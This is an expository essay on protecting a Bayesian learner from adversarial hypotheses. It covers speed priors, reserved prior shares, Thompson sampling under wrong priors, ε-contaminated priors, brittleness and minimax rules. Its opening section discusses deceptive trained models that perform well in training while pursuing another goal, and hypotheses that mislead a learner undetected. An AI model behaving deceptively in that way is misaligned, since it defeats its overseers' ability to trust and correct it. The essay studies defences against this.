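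The same post mentions a more severe penalty, which arises in neural networks without weight sharing. Each step of computation in such a network uses its own parameters, so training has to set them all correctly. The post reports Christiano's view that these networks are probably benign. But their penalty on computation rises in proportion to the number of steps, whereas a speed prior's penalty rises only with the logarithm of that number. If each step added even one bit, an honest hypothesis that needed 2^40 steps would be penalized by about a trillion bits instead of 40.

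For trained models, the debate is about *deception*, in which a model performs well during training while pursuing a different goal. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews this debate, starting from the conjecture that the fastest program for a task is not deceptive if the task does not require deception. The intuition is that a deceptive model must compute both how to do the task and why doing it well serves its own goal, and the second computation takes extra time.

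The main objection is that the fastest program may search for other programs. As *Musings on the Speed Prior* explains, the quickest search usually finds the program that is easiest to reach, which is likely to be simple but not necessarily fast. A penalty on the outer program's running time could therefore bring back the preference for simplicity that caused the original problem. The review uses "forwarding" the speed prior to mean making the inner search favour speed too, and treats this as the central unsolved difficulty.

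There is also a formal argument that the smallest circuit for some tasks is deceptive. According to the review, it assumes that a deceptive solution can arise on at least one task, then constructs another task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. That would refute a universal guarantee, but it is little evidence of how often the smallest circuits for ordinary tasks are deceptive. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues the opposite side and does not fully accept the proof.

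Limiting a model's longest running time leaves it spare computation on every easy input, which it could use for something else. For this reason, Paul Colognese argues, according to the review, that a penalty on average running time is more robust. The review also describes practical ways to impose such penalties, such as training a small model and enlarging it slowly until it performs well enough, but says most are too inefficient to compete with ordinary training. A model under pressure to be fast may also learn shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs. That would reduce accuracy beyond the loss of 27.7 nats, and the theorems about speed priors do not measure this further loss.

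The review warns that many of these arguments lack formal proofs and that it is unclear how well they apply to neural networks. On this evidence, it would be unwise to treat a speed penalty as a reliable defence. It could still be useful as one defence among several, since the loss of predictive accuracy is limited.

### Deleting hypotheses

Deleting D outright would not reduce predictive accuracy. H and N would divide D's share in proportion to their weights, and H's prior weight would rise from 0.01 to 0.011. The danger is that someone trying to delete D would remove H by mistake.

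A hypothesis with no weight can never regain any, so the learner loses its guarantee relative to H and can at best keep close to the best surviving hypothesis. Suppose this survivor gives a probability of 0.95 to an outcome whose true probability is 0.99. Its expected excess loss at each step is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) = 0.025 nats

Mistakenly deleting H adds 2.5 nats of loss after a hundred steps and about 25,000 after a million. A 40-bit penalty on H adds at most 27.7 nats however long the run, if H's running time stays at 2^40 steps. The loss from deletion becomes the larger of the two after about 1,120 steps. For a long-running learner, it is therefore usually better to penalise a suspicious hypothesis heavily than to delete it, unless the developer is almost certain that it is adversarial.

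Any practical learner has to delete some hypotheses, because it cannot run programs of unlimited length for unlimited time. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant proposed limiting both length and running time, and pointed out that a form of the guarantee still holds. Compared with any program inside the limits, the learner's excess loss is at most that program's length in bits. This compares the learner with the best fast program instead of the truth, so the loss in accuracy depends on how good fast approximations are. The participant was optimistic about this, arguing that most of science outside particle physics already consists of finding effective approximations.

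### When the learner also chooses actions

A forecaster sees what happens at every step, whatever it predicted, but a learner that acts usually sees only the result of the action it chose. The standard model of this is the *bandit problem*, in which the learner picks one of several actions at each step, receives a random reward, and never finds out what rewards the other actions would have given.

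*Thompson sampling* is a popular Bayesian method for such problems. At each step it draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a limit on how much expected reward the method loses by starting from the wrong prior:

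2T²εB

T is the number of steps, which Simchowitz and colleagues write as H. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. ε is the *total variation distance* between the learner's prior and the true distribution of problems, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The comparator is Thompson sampling with the correct prior.

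The bound contains T² because the probability of a changed action and the possible loss that follows both grow with T. On average, the posteriors from the two priors differ by at most 2ε at any step, so the wrong prior changes the action chosen at that step with probability at most 2ε. Over T steps, the probability that it changes any action is at most 2Tε. Once the two histories diverge, the learner could lose up to B at each of the T steps.

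The table compares this with the cost for a pure forecaster when ε is 0.001 and B is 1. The forecaster changes its prior by reserving a share of 0.001, which moves the prior by at most 0.001 in total variation distance.

| Steps | Most extra log loss for the forecaster, whole run | Most reward lost by Thompson sampling | Most reward that any method could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 nats | 0.2 | 10 |
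| 100 | 0.001 nats | 20 | 100 |
| 500 | 0.001 nats | 500 | 500 |

With the wrong prior, the learner can lose at most 2 per cent of what is at stake at ten steps, and at most 20 per cent at a hundred. From 500 steps onwards the limit is 100 per cent or more, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that nobody could improve the limit by much in the worst case. For problems with many more actions than steps and ε far below 1/T, they construct pairs of priors for which the loss is close to T²ε/2, a quarter of the limit with B = 1. These pairs are specially chosen, and many changes of the same size would do less harm. Some Bayesian methods, however, are even more sensitive than Thompson sampling. The paper's example is a learner that takes a particular action whenever its prior gives any weight to that action being best. An arbitrarily small change in the prior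 can alter every decision this learner makes. This is relevant to guards that respond to a hypothesis merely because it has some weight.

### Why actions make a wrong prior harder to correct

Suppose an honest hypothesis and an adversarial one predict the same reward for action 1. The honest hypothesis correctly predicts that action 2 is better, while the adversarial one predicts that action 2 gives no reward. As long as the learner takes action 1, both hypotheses predict equally well and neither gains weight. Thompson sampling tries action 2 only when it draws the honest hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a weight of 0.01, the average wait is 100 steps. If a speed penalty lowers the honest hypothesis's weight by 40 bits and leaves the adversarial one's unchanged, the wait becomes about a trillion times longer. The same penalty delayed the forecaster by 41 observations.

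*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the drawback of screening out actions. Under Thompson sampling, an action whose prior probability of being best is below 1/T gets less than one trial on average in a run of T steps. This avoids a lot of wasted effort when the prior is right, but if the prior is wrong, the learner never collects the data that would correct it.

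Their own limit is less pessimistic than the one from Simchowitz and colleagues, in that the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². It measures the error in the prior by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which here is the average log of the ratio between the true prior's probability and the probability the learner's prior gives. With rewards between 0 and 1, the wrong prior adds at most

√(A × divergence ÷ 2)

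to the average regret per step, where A is the number of actions and the comparator is the best single action in hindsight. The formula assumes that the qualities of the actions are independent of one another, and the divergence is that of the prior for a single action.

This lets us compare changes of weight. Reserving a share ε produces a divergence of at most −ln(1 − ε). For two actions and ε = 0.001, that adds at most 0.032 per step to the regret Thompson sampling already has, or 3.2 over a hundred steps. Deleting a hypothesis that the true prior allows makes the divergence infinite, and the formula then gives no bound on the regret. Reserving a share was also the milder change for forecasts, but here the regret it adds can keep growing with the number of steps.

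Older results show that the average regret of Thompson sampling goes to zero as the run gets longer, which seems to contradict this. Cai and colleagues explain that those results fix one problem and let the run grow, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. The worst-case results allow a harder problem for each longer run, with less prior weight on the true model. They cite Liu and Li (2016), where total regret under a bad prior grows like √(T/ρ), with ρ the prior weight of the true model. For a forecaster, the corresponding limit is ln(1/ρ). Reducing the true model's prior weight by 40 bits adds 27.7 nats to the forecaster's limit but multiplies the limit on regret by about a million, making the regret limit meaningless in most applications.

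Recent papers differ on how much this matters in practice, but their findings are compatible. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the analysis to problems where new information arrives before each decision, and again finds a penalty that does not fade with time. It also notes that Thompson sampling can be highly sensitive when the prior gives the best action too little chance of being best. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports simulations in which changing the prior's mean, spread and shape made almost no difference to regret. Those simulations used Gaussian priors, which spread some weight over every possible value, and the variations were moderate, so no prior came close to ruling out the truth. The results suggest that ordinary errors in setting a prior do little harm, but they don't show whether the same holds for a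 guard that heavily penalises or deletes hypotheses.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) examines what happens when none of the learner's models is true. In the simplest case, Thompson sampling chooses between two actions using two wrong models that recommend different actions. If each action produces data that favour the model recommending it, the learner eventually settles permanently on one model and its action. Early chance events determine which, and the action may be the worse one. If each action produces data that favour the other model, the learner keeps switching between the two forever. In both cases, the average loss per step need not shrink, however much data the learner collects.

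Their example is a monopolist who sets prices while learning about demand but is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. If the monopolist overestimates the reaction, it eventually settles on one price permanently. If it underestimates the reaction, it may alternate between a high price and a low one indefinitely, because sales are lower than either model predicts at the high price and higher than either predicts at the low price.

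An adversarial hypothesis would benefit from the first of these patterns. D could do damage only by making a visible error at step 101, and it lost most of its weight as a result. But if a hypothesis steers the learner towards an action whose results confirm that hypothesis, it can do damage at every step without ever losing weight.

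## Epsilon-contaminated priors and the intervals they give

A developer who reserves a share of the prior must decide which component receives it, which is awkward when the worry is an adversarial hypothesis that nobody has identified. Robust Bayesian statisticians leave the share unassigned and work out the conclusions for every possible way of assigning it. The learner then reports a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the width of that range measures how much precision it gives up for robustness.

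Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, express uncertainty about a prior through a class of priors of the form

π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq

Here π0 is a prior the analyst trusts, ε is the amount of error the analyst thinks it may contain, and q is any prior from a stated set of "contaminations". If ε is 0.01, every prior in the class gives each hypothesis at least 99 per cent of its weight under π0, and the remaining 1 per cent of the total weight is distributed according to q.

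### The highest and lowest posterior probability

The posterior probability of a set of hypotheses A depends on q, and Berger and Berliner ask how far it can vary over the class. The derivation is short when q can be any prior. Walley (2002) gives the derivation in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle* and credits an equivalent formula to a 1973 paper by the statistician Peter Huber.

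Let m be the probability of the observed data under the trusted mixture, and let P0(A) be the posterior probability of A under the trusted prior. The trusted part of π contributes (1 − ε)m to the probability of the data, and a fraction P0(A) of this comes from A. If q puts all its weight on a single hypothesis, the contamination contributes ε times the probability of the data under that hypothesis.

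To make A as probable as possible, q should therefore put everything on the hypothesis in A that fits the data best. To make A as improbable as possible, it should put everything on the best-fitting hypothesis outside A. Dividing through by (1 − ε)m gives

upper probability of A = [P0(A) + k × r(A)] ÷ [1 + k × r(A)]

lower probability of A = P0(A) ÷ [1 + k × r(not A)]

where k is ε/(1 − ε), and r(A) is the probability that the best-fitting hypothesis in A gave to the data, divided by m. The ratio r shows how much better a contamination could have predicted the data than the trusted prior did. A small ε gives a narrow range only if r is not large.

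### The forecaster's interval

Suppose the forecaster trusts only H and N, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and has never thought of D. The contamination may be placed on any of the three. After the hundred outcomes of the worked example, the data have a probability of 0.366 under both H and D, and N's contribution is negligible. Under the trusted mixture their probability is 0.1 × 0.366, so r for D is 10.

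With ε = 0.01, k × r is 0.101, and the upper probability of D is 0.101/1.101, or 0.092. With that weight on D, the forecast at step 101 is 0.908 × 0.99 + 0.092 × 0.01 = 0.90. If q puts no weight on D, the forecast is 0.99.

| ε | Most weight D can have at the start | Most weight D can have after 100 steps | Probability of the true outcome at step 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
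| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.99 |

D's possible weight grows because the trusted prior gave H only a tenth of its weight. Once N's weight is negligible, D is weighed only against that tenth, and D fits the data as well as H does. If the forecaster had instead trusted H with 0.9 and N with 0.1, r would be only 1.1. D's weight could reach 0.011 for ε = 0.01 and 0.11 for ε = 0.1, and the lower ends of the forecast would be 0.98 and 0.88.

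This dependence on the trusted prior is general. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, connect it to *prior-data conflict*, where the data support values to which the prior gave little or no weight. In one example, the trusted prior for an unknown average is a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The largest r was 4.7 for twenty measurements simulated with a true average of 0, and 2,097 for twenty simulated with a true average of 4. With ε = 0.01, a contamination could receive at most 4.5 per cent of the posterior probability in the first case and 95 per cent in the second.

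A developer who wants narrow intervals therefore has a reason to choose a good trusted prior as well as a small ε. But a conflict between that prior and the data becomes visible only after the data arrive. Replacing the prior then with one that fits better would use the data twice and understate the uncertainty.

### What the lost precision amounts to

At ε = 0.01, the forecaster's interval is 0.09 wide. Someone who will act only if the probability is above 0.95 would act under the trusted prior, but the interval includes values on both sides of 0.95, so it doesn't determine whether they should act. At ε = 0.1, the interval includes values on both sides of 0.5, so it doesn't determine whether the outcome is more likely than not. Choosing a single action or forecast from such an interval requires another rule, such as minimax.

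The previous section's limit, that reserving a share of 0.01 adds at most 0.01 nats to the forecaster's total loss, still holds for every prior in the class, though these widths seem hard to reconcile with it. If the whole contamination goes to D, the forecaster starts with 0.109 of the weight on hypotheses that predict well, instead of 0.1, and so loses 0.086 nats less than the trusted mixture over the first hundred steps. At step 101 it loses 0.095 nats more, so its total loss is 0.009 nats higher. For ε = 0.1, it loses 0.64 nats less over the first hundred steps and 0.74 nats more at step 101.

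The danger is visible in the interval but not in the total loss, and it is visible before step 101, when the forecaster can still wait or ask someone.

Walley deliberately gives up some precision by using a very large contamination, ε = 10/19, or slightly more than a half, to get intervals with a property that ordinary Bayesian ones lack. For any level α up to 0.1, the chance that the true value receives an upper probability of α or less is at most α. This holds whatever the true value is and whatever rule the experimenter used to decide when to stop collecting data.

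Walley illustrates the loss of accuracy with marbles drawn from a bag and replaced each time. The first five draws are not red, the sixth is red, and the trusted prior is uniform. The standard Bayesian answer gives a probability of 0.06 that the chance of drawing red is at least one half. With the contaminated prior, that probability ranges from 0.015 to 0.458, which hardly counts as evidence. With one red marble in twelve draws, the upper end would be 0.042. In this example, contamination roughly doubles the data needed for a confident conclusion.

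### What more data can and cannot repair

More observations usually make the choice of prior less important, but whether they help here depends on the question. Suppose the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the trusted prior for their mean is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sample average is exactly the true mean, 0. The formulas above then give the following results.

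| Measurements | Lower probability of the usual 95% interval, ε = 0.01 | The same, ε = 0.1 | Lower probability that the mean is within 0.1 of the truth, ε = 0.1 | Widening that restores 95% at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 1.3 times |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.36 | above 0.999 | 1.7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 | 0.055 | above 0.999 | 2.0 times |

A fixed neighbourhood of the truth becomes certain again as data accumulate, because every value outside it fits worse and worse. The usual 95 per cent interval shrinks, so a value just outside it always fits about 15 per cent as well as the best value. The trusted prior spreads its weight over a range that grows wider relative to the interval, so its fit relative to the best value falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of measurements. The ratio r for values outside the interval therefore grows like √n, and the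 interval's lower probability falls towards zero.

As the last column shows, doubling the width of the interval restores the guarantee even after a million measurements, because the fit falls off so steeply away from the best value. Walley finds similar factors for the chance of a yes/no outcome under the much larger contamination. When the outcome occurs 30 per cent of the time, his 95 per cent intervals are 1.8 times the standard length after a thousand observations, 2.2 times after a million and 2.7 times after ten billion.

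*A Robust Bayesian Interpretation of Likelihood Regions* (Wasserman, 1989) showed that contaminating the prior has relatively little effect on the posterior probability of regions made up of the best-fitting values. Al-Labadi and Evans later generalised this kind of result.

None of this fixes the forecaster's interval, because r for D stays at 10 no matter how long the run before step 101 is. Abraham and Cadre study how many new observations it takes to reach a given degree of robustness, but no number of ordinary observations is enough against D. The forecaster would need an observation for which H and D give different predictions and little is at stake.

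### Narrowing the set of contaminations

The worst contaminations so far put all their weight on a single hypothesis. An analyst who thinks this implausible can restrict q. Besides arbitrary contaminations, Berger and Berliner consider those that are symmetric with a single peak, and those that leave the whole prior π with a single peak. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) calculates how far the posterior mean, the posterior variance and the probability of a set can vary when q has a single peak.

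Another restriction limits how concentrated q can be, for example by capping its density at ten times the trusted prior's density at every value. With this cap, in the table's example with ε = 0.1, the lower probability of the usual 95 per cent interval never falls below 0.90, however many measurements there are.

Sivaganesan (1996), in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, proves that such restrictions work in general for a single unknown quantity. If the contaminations' densities all stay below a common limit, the largest gap between the posterior mean and the best-fitting value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. If their slopes also stay below a common limit, or if they all have a single peak at the same fixed point, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

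Restricting the class of priors matters more for models with many unknowns. In *Local sensitivity diagnostics for Bayesian inference*, Gustafson and Wasserman show that for some broad classes of priors, several measures of sensitivity to a small change in the prior grow like n^(k/2), where n is the sample size and k is now the number of unknowns. With ten unknowns, ten times as much data would make such a measure 100,000 times larger. They also find that suitable restrictions on the class help.

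In the published discussion of Sivaganesan's paper, Fabrizio Ruggeri remarked that the cure is to give up "some (often unreasonable) priors", such as those that put a lump of weight on a single point. A q that puts a lump of weight on D is such a prior. Suppose q may give each hypothesis at most ten times its trusted weight. D's trusted weight is zero, so q must give it zero too. The forecaster's interval then shrinks to the single value 0.99, because the restriction assumes that D is false.

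Requiring q to have a single peak, at H, halves the width of the interval. We can order all the hypotheses that copy H for a hundred steps by the probability they give to the true outcome at step 101, from 0.01 for D to 0.99 for H. A q that peaks at H cannot give D more weight than the hypotheses in between. The most damaging q then spreads its weight evenly along this scale and predicts 0.50 on average. The lower end of the forecast rises from 0.90 to 0.945 for ε = 0.01, and from 0.47 to 0.73 for ε = 0.1.

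This assumption is sensible for measurement errors, because small errors are usually more common than large ones. An adversary has no reason to prefer small errors, and simulators who wanted to mislead the learner would choose whichever forecast did the most damage. The assumption halves the interval, but it may be false in the case the guard is meant for.

### Letting the data choose the prior

An analyst who wants a single answer can select one prior from the class. Berger and Berliner spend most of their paper on selecting the *type-II maximum likelihood* prior, the one under which the observed data were most probable. The analyst then applies Bayes' theorem to that prior. The method is related to empirical Bayes methods, which also estimate the prior from the data.

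If contaminations are arbitrary, the selected q puts all its weight on the hypothesis that fits best. Using this q restores a single forecast, and it works well when the trusted prior was merely chosen carelessly. If someone trusted N too much, the contamination would go to H and they would recover a little faster.

After a hundred steps of the worked example, however, H and D fit equally well, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. The forecast is 0.99 if q goes to H and 0.90, the bottom of the interval, if q goes to D. Even the smallest advantage in fit would decide the choice, and D might have one. Suppose D gave 0.995 to each of the first hundred outcomes, where H gave 0.99. With ε = 0.01, the whole contamination would then go to D, and the forecast at step 101 would drop to 0.85. A method that favors past fit is therefore poorly suited to guarding against hypotheses that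 deceive by fitting past data well.

### Contaminations chosen with hindsight

The interval's endpoints come from picking the worst q after seeing the data, which can make the interval far too cautious. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, study *dilation*, where the interval widens whatever the learner observes.

If the trusted prior gives an event even odds and ε = 0.01, the event's probability ranges from 0.495 to 0.505. Observing one toss of a fair coin unrelated to the event widens the range to 0.490 to 0.510, whether the coin lands heads or tails. After ten tosses, the range is 0.04 to 0.96. The trusted prior gave the observed sequence of ten tosses a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so a contaminating distribution that gave that sequence probability 1 gains a factor of 1,024 in weight relative to the trusted prior. That distribution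 can also assign the event any probability given the sequence.

Dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that some researchers who encountered dilation in an expert system suggested not collecting the information. Constantinos Goutis argued in the published discussion that dilation reveals uncertainty that already existed, because the learner knew little about how the two events were related. Wasserman and Seidenfeld concluded that robust Bayesians need not worry yet but should not dismiss the problem.

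The same effect can occur for the forecaster if q can be placed on any rule. One such rule lists the hundred observed outcomes in advance, gives each a probability of 1, and gives the true outcome at step 101 a probability of 0. It fits the data 2.7 times as well as H does. With ε = 0.01, its weight could reach 0.22, which would lower the forecast to 0.78. On a typical run, H has a log loss of about 0.056 nats per step and such a list has none, so after a thousand steps the difference is about 56 nats. The interval for the next outcome then covers nearly all of the range from 0 to 1.

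Nobody could write that list before seeing the data, except by luck. If H is true, a hypothesis fixed in advance has at most a 1 in 20 chance of fitting the data 20 times as well as H after any given number of steps. So an adversarial hypothesis fixed in advance can be expected at best to tie with H, as D does. An analyst who lets q range over every conceivable rule is guarding mostly against contaminations that could be specified only after seeing the data.

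### Whether Bayesian inference is brittle

A series of papers from 2013 onwards examined the consequences of this kind of hindsight. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) summarises conditions under which arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model can produce arbitrarily large changes in the posterior value of a quantity of interest.

The fuller paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), finds that inference is robust if the class of priors has finitely many parameters, as with all bell curves whose mean and variance lie in given ranges, but brittle if the analyst fixes only finitely many features of the prior, such as an average, and leaves everything else open.

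Suppose the data are numbers between 0 and 1 from an unknown distribution, and the analyst knows beforehand only that the distribution's expected mean is 0.3. The probability that a number is at least 0.6 can then be at most 0.5, since otherwise the expected mean would exceed 0.3. After precise measurements, however many, the upper limit on that probability rises to 1. This is because the prior could contain one distribution that puts nearly all its mass above 0.6 and a tiny amount on each observed point, while every other distribution puts none on those points. The data would then rule out all the others, leaving a distribution in which a number is almost certain to be above 0.6.

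In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a later update for a statistics blog, Owhadi and Scovel accept that these worst priors "look nasty" but deny that they are isolated cases. They argue that learning and robustness conflict. A strong constraint on how probable the data must be makes the posterior robust but prevents learning. As the analyst relaxes the constraint, learning becomes possible but the posterior becomes brittle.

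In the discussion under their post, David Rohde suggested dividing the range of possible values into intervals and specifying probabilities for those. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this restores robustness if the division is coarse enough, but said that it reduces the ability to converge on the truth. The statistician Christian Hennig objected to a related result, about priors that give no weight to a region around the truth. He argued that a Bayesian can avoid such priors because they look silly.

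Owhadi and Scovel granted this for cases where the set of possible parameters is bounded (more exactly, compact) and contains the truth, because a prior with some weight near every possible value is then robust in their sense. No prior is robust in that sense when the set is unbounded. They also said that even a smooth, sensible prior can fail when the truth lies outside the model, to a degree that depends on how wrong the model is. This last case, a failure of realizability, is the most relevant to a learner in a complicated world.

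*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) gives a more reassuring result. For fixed data, a small change in the prior changes the posterior by at most a constant times the size of the change, and this covers ε-contamination classes. The paper also explains why this does not contradict brittleness. In the forecaster's case, for example, D's possible weight after a hundred steps is about 10ε when ε is small, and it goes to zero with ε. But the constant depends on the data. For the usual 95 per cent interval in the table, it grows like √n, so contamination that is harmless with a hundred measurements may not be harmless with a million.

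For someone guarding against D, the main lesson of the brittleness results is to define the class of priors carefully. A class that allows at most, say, 1 per cent of the weight to be wrong, and only on a specified list of hypotheses, gives usable intervals, but a class that only fixes a few averages may not.

### Starting from near-ignorance

If ε = 1, the trusted prior has no weight and the class contains every prior. Any set that excludes at least one possible hypothesis then has a lower probability of 0, which stays 0 after seeing data as long as an excluded hypothesis remains possible. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) reports that Walley proved a general version of this result, in which completely uninformative prior beliefs lead to completely uninformative posterior beliefs, whatever the type and amount of data.

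Walley's alternative was *near-ignorance*, a set of priors that is uninformative about the questions of interest but still allows learning. In the best-known example, the imprecise Dirichlet model, the probability of a yes/no outcome initially ranges from 0 to 1. After the outcome has occurred n times in a row, the range is n/(n + s) to 1, where s sets the degree of caution. With s = 2, a hundred occurrences narrow it to 0.98 to 1. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, adds that near-ignorance classes have the advantage of not becoming less precise when the data conflict with a trusted prior, as contamination classes do, provided their form does not depend on where the truth lies.

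Learning can fail if the learner sees the outcome only through an imperfect instrument. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) proves a condition under which a near-ignorant learner never learns about a quantity that it cannot observe directly. This happens because the learner's set of priors includes some that are arbitrarily close to certainty. Suppose a sensor misreports a coin 1 per cent of the time and shows a hundred heads in a row. Under a prior that makes it almost certain that the coin always lands tails, sensor errors can remain the most probable explanation for all hundred reports. For any amount of data, the set contains a prior extreme enough for this to hold, so the lower probability of heads stays at 0. With a perfect sensor, a single head would refute the claim that the coin always lands tails.

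The 2009 paper presents this as strong evidence against using near-ignorance in real problems. Removing the most extreme priors would allow learning, but the analyst would then have to justify which ones to remove. Contamination classes with ε below 1 avoid the failure to learn because every prior in them keeps a fixed share of the trusted prior. In the coin example, the probability that the trusted prior gives to a coin that often lands heads eventually outweighs any contamination.

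Near-ignorance about H and D would be worse for the forecaster than any contamination considered so far. The set would include priors that favour D over H by arbitrarily large factors, and the first hundred steps would not correct them, so the interval at step 101 would be 0.01 to 0.99.

### Contaminated sets in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have recently used contamination classes, but often to contaminate the *likelihood*, the assumed process that generates the data. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses such a class to describe a data source that only approximately matches the analyst's assumptions. This protects against corrupted or unusual data, which is a different threat from D.

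In *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026) contaminate both the prior and the likelihood. Their model predicts a number as a weighted sum of many fixed, randomly chosen functions of the input, and it learns only the weights. They prove that when a share η of the likelihood is contaminated, the lowest predictive density is at most 1 − η times the standard one. They present the method as a way to get cautious intervals and do not claim that it lowers test error.

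Their bound implies that, to guarantee 95 per cent coverage, an interval must contain at least 0.95/(1 − η) of the probability in the standard prediction. For a bell-shaped prediction, this makes the interval at least 5 per cent wider than the standard one when η is 0.01, and at least 31 per cent wider when η is 0.04. When η is 0.05, no finite interval is enough, because one outcome in twenty might fall anywhere.

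The bound has no term for ε, the contamination of the prior, so it can't be used to estimate how much guarding against D would add. The addition could be large in a model with more coefficients than training examples. Many settings of the coefficients then fit the training data equally well, and between them they can usually predict any value for a new input. If a contaminated prior can put more than 5 per cent of the posterior on such settings, a guaranteed 95 per cent interval has to be infinitely wide even when the data are clean.

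## Minimax, minimax regret and restricted Bayes rules

An interval of probabilities, like those in the previous section, may not determine which action to take, so the learner needs a further rule. Statisticians' rules differ mainly in how much they increase the loss in ordinary cases to reduce it in the worst case.

### Three rules applied to one table

Suppose a learner can trust its prior and act fully on the forecast, hedge by acting on it only in part, or ignore it. The table gives each option's loss, in arbitrary units, and its regret, defined here as its loss minus the loss of the best option in the same situation.

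| Option | Loss, no adversary | Loss, adversary | Regret, no adversary | Regret, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the prior | 1 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Hedge | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignore the prior | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The *minimax rule* selects the option whose largest loss is smallest. The largest losses are 20, 7 and 6, so a learner using this rule ignores its prior. The *minimax regret rule* selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 14, 1 and 4, so a learner using this rule hedges.

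A Bayesian needs a probability p that there is an adversary. The expected losses are 1 + 19p for trusting the prior, 2 + 5p for hedging and 5 + p for ignoring the prior. Trusting is best if p is below 1/14, or about 7 per cent, hedging is best between 1/14 and 3/4, and ignoring the prior is best above 3/4.

### Paying for cases nobody believes in

Compared with hedging, ignoring the prior reduces the loss by 1 unit if there is an adversary and increases it by 3 if there isn't. Under minimax, the choice is to ignore the prior, as it would be for a Bayesian who thinks an adversary at least 75 per cent likely, even if everyone involved puts the chance at one in a million. The choice would stay the same if ignoring the prior lost 5.99 units without an adversary, because minimax depends only on each option's maximum loss.

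Economists have a related objection, that the minimax rule focuses on the worst situation however bad it is. Puppe and Schlag (2006) examine this objection using John Milnor's 1954 axioms, which single out the minimax rule. They show that the axioms still single out that rule if the possible outcomes in different situations overlap. But if every outcome in some situations is worse than every outcome in the rest, the axioms also allow a decision-maker to ignore the bad situations. The table meets this condition, since losses run from 1 to 5 without an adversary and from 6 to 20 with one. Someone who accepts the axioms could therefore ignore the adversary and trust the prior, so the axioms alone don't justify the guard.

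A learner can assume the worst about how an adversary would attack and still use a probability for whether an attack comes. One defence of minimax is that an adversary who knows the learner's rule will pick the most damaging attack. This is a good reason to assume the worst attack, but it doesn't show that an adversary exists.

If that probability is itself uncertain, the learner can assign it a range and apply minimax to the expected losses. For p between 0 and 0.1, the largest expected losses are 2.9 for trusting, 2.5 for hedging and 5.1 for ignoring, so the learner hedges. If the range is instead 0 to 0.05, the learner trusts the prior. Any disagreement is then about the upper end of the range, which someone still has to choose. A later section applies this use of minimax to credal sets.

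### When an option nobody takes changes the choice

Minimax regret avoids the waste because it counts only losses that another option would have prevented. But this makes the choice depend on which other options are available.

Suppose a fourth option, doing the opposite of whatever the prior recommends, loses 30 without an adversary and nothing with one. The best achievable loss against an adversary then falls from 6 to 0, so the largest regrets become 20 for trusting the prior, 7 for hedging, 6 for ignoring it and 29 for doing the opposite. The minimax-regret choice therefore changes from hedging to ignoring the prior, even though the new option is not chosen.

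This violates *Chernoff's condition*, which says that an option worth choosing from a list must still be worth choosing from any shorter list that includes it. The University of Washington's *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance* gives the example of a diner who picks chocolate cake from a menu of two cakes and ice cream, then switches to lemon cake on learning that the ice cream has run out. Similarly, the learner ignores the prior when it has four options but hedges when the unwanted fourth option is removed.

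A defender can reply that the fourth option is relevant because it shows that the 6 units lost by ignoring the prior were avoidable, and regret is supposed to measure avoidable loss. This reply is more convincing when somebody might seriously choose the extra option. A developer could list the serious options in advance and consider only those, but the result would then depend on who wrote the list.

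Keeping to a list of options is harder when decisions come one after another, because options lapse. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that it is unclear whether forgone options should still count. If the fourth option expires before the learner acts, the learner ignores the prior if it still counts that option and hedges if it doesn't. Halpern and Leung characterise when counting forgone options guarantees a form of consistency between earlier plans and later choices.

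Another safeguard applies when the learner has a set of priors. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, define the regret of an option as the largest average gain, under any prior in the set, from switching to another option. They prove that the single option with the smallest regret is never *dominated*, meaning that no alternative is better on average under every prior in the set. Adding an option can change the choice, but the new choice is not dominated either.

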